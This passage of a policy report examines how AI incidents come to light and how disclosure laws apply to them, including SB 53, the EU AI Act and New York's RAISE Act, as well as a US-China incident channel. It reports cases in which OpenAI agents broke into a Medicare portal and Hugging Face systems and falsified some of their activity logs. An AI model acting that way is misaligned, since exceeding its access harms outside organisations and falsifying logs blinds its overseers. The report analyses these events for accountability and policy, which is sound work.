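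Google confirmed its incident about four months after it happened, and only after journalists had reported it. That looks more like withholding information, although Google may have told the affected organisation privately long before then.

Governments learned about dangerous events late, and largely from the developers. The case that their ignorance sped up AI development is weaker. If Australia had known in August, it could have closed its portal a month sooner, but it had no power over training in San Francisco. The knowledge of OpenAI's own leaders mattered more, since the company paused some of its training after discovering the attack on Hugging Face.

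Finding incidents is also expensive. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents, and says its review uses about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, a year would cost over $180 million. Laws that require developers to disclose only what they have found give them a reason not to look, because not looking saves money and leaves them with nothing embarrassing to report.

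### What the disclosure rules require

Several laws now oblige developers to tell governments or the public about their systems.

| Rule | What a developer must reveal | To whom | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Serious incidents, without undue delay, and documents on request | The European Commission and its AI Office | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| **California's SB 53** | Critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The state Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
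| **California's AB 2013** | Details of training data | The public | January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Safety incidents within 72 hours | State authorities | January 2027 |

California's law sets a 15-day reporting deadline and requires faster reporting when there is an imminent risk of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). New York's limit is 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. WXXI News gives the date the New York law takes effect.

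To apply these deadlines to the 2026 cases, we assume that both run from the day the developer discovers an incident. If the laws had covered the Medicare break-in, New York's would have required a report by 15 August and California's by 27 August. OpenAI wrote on 10 September, after both deadlines. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have met both easily, because the weeks before a company understands its own alarms don't count towards either deadline.

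#### Thresholds that the incidents didn't meet

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's law, according to Mission Local. LawAI thinks three of the law's four categories of incident clearly don't apply to the attack, and that a threshold of $1 billion in damage is exceptionally high for a basic reporting duty.

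The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must materially increase the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their activity logs, but lawyers could dispute whether a test of hacking ability is a test designed to provoke deception, and how much the incident increased the risk of catastrophe. LawAI finds it possible that the attack met one or more of these conditions, but much less clear that it met them all.

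OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposed amendments would extend the law to incidents like OpenAI's own by making developers monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI may have wanted to repair its reputation, or to make competitors do the monitoring it was already paying for.

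The EU's rules have a similar gap. A developer must report serious incidents only after it has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI says an unreleased internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI distinguishes it from the unreleased model, so a regulator might argue that the duty applied.

Article 91 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documents it needs to check compliance. The Commission can fine the company for misleading answers, and it doesn't have to wait for the company to report an incident before asking. But it has to know what to ask for, so it could not have requested the records of an incident that OpenAI's own executives had not yet recognised.

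#### Trade secrets and security

Much of what developers report will stay with a small number of officials. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The reports legislators receive may leave out whatever the company calls a trade secret, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish its own report on the incidents reported to it. The EU also requires officials to protect trade secrets.

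Confidential reporting lets a government learn about a danger without telling every competitor what the model can do. But if a regulator misjudges a report or fails to act on it, nobody else can object.

California also requires large developers to periodically send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. This requirement could cover unreleased models, but officials see only a summary of the company's own judgment, and in June OpenAI judged that the test could continue.

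The designers of California's SB 53 expected companies to know more than officials. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement such laws, describes a bargain in which developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. According to the report, California still has to improve its ability to evaluate AI systems and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, some of its contributors and advisers have joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports. These moves spread expertise but make it harder to find checkers with no ties to the companies.

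SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and Illinois now has an audit law. Audits could in principle catch problems that a reporting deadline can't. An auditor with access to internal records might have found the late-May sighting at OpenAI and asked why nobody had told the security team, but one who reviewed only written policies would probably have missed it.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, it can't compel a company to hand over the auditor's findings. State prosecutors have stronger powers once an incident has occurred. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents.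 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

### Whether there is an arms race with China

Companies also tell governments about foreign rivals, and officials may find these claims even harder to check than incident reports. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece from before Trump's second term, argues that the industry uses fear of China to resist regulation. Its evidence includes the more than $85 million that Meta spent on a campaign through the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who start out in favour of regulation change their tone when he mentions China.

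TIME reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told the White House that a new model from DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrowing, and asked it to cut regulation. But officials were already saying similar things. A month earlier, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had warned that China would win if unnecessary rules held America back. Many of the administration's technology officials came from a circle of investors who had long disliked such rules, so lobbyists may have been telling them what they already believed.

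A company's claim about China can be true even if it serves the company's interests. DeepSeek reported that its model performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best at a far lower price. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief gives a country a reason to keep racing, whether or not it would win.

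A threat from China, even a real one, is a reason to oppose a rule only to the extent that following the rule shrinks the American lead. A law that added six months of testing to each model might use up most of a narrow lead. Requiring companies to report an incident to a state agency within 15 days would barely affect it, unless a report leaked and helped a competitor. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, also rejects the idea that safety conflicts with winning, because he sees no point in winning with AI that works against its owners.

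Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, disputes that there is an arms race in spending. He led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he estimated that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the American defence budget. He sees a competition in adoption, in which armed forces try to work out how to use the technology. He argues that in most military revolutions, learning how to use a technology, such as tanks, has mattered more than having it first or having the best version.

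If Scharre is right, a country gains little by getting a model three months before its rival, and it would be foolish to skip safety tests to do so. Supporters of racing would reply that if AI, unlike tanks, can speed up its own development, a three-month lead might become much longer.

The defence budget also leaves out the companies that build the models, such as Anthropic with its huge commitments to buy computing power. So a race between developers may be well under way even if there is no arms race between defence ministries. Scharre himself worries about an arms race in speed, in which commanders hand decisions to machines because the other side's machines react faster. Like Rendall and colleagues, he thinks that rivals will find AI harder to compare than aircraft or ships.

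### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risks, but the talks went badly. The Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

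The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until May 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. The news revealed a danger as well as a lead, and the two governments responded by discussing an emergency channel. That response fits poorly with the expectation that news of a rival's capability feeds a race, although both governments may also have sped up their own programmes in private.

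The US and China announced an agreement in late September, which the White House called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. In the announcement, they didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

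In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He said the governments also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the channel was still under development on 12 November.

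A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows about the incident. Suppose an OpenAI agent had broken into a Chinese ministry's website on the day another entered the Medicare portal. Even with a perfect hotline, Washington might not have been able to warn Beijing until August, because OpenAI hadn't noticed. If the company had then spent another month checking its facts before telling Washington, Chinese investigators might have found the intrusion first, traced it to an American company and concluded that the United States had ordered it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

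The most useful warning might be short. It would state which systems were affected, when the incident happened, whether it was still going on, and that nobody had ordered it. This would reveal little about how the model works, but it would show that an American or Chinese model could break into a protected system. A government that wanted to hide this might delay the warning or make it vague.

The other side would also have to decide whether to believe it. A state caught spying could claim an AI agent had acted alone. Detailed records of the agent's actions would be better proof, but would reveal more about the model and the security flaws it had used. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two countries protect such information.

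They also have to agree on what is serious enough to report. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, a break-in like the one at Medicare would not be reported through the channel. Triolo thinks an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. That would catch such cases early, but it could also produce many reports, since OpenAI alone has already had to notify more than 100 organisations around the world. Officials who regularly receive minor warnings may be slow to notice a major one.
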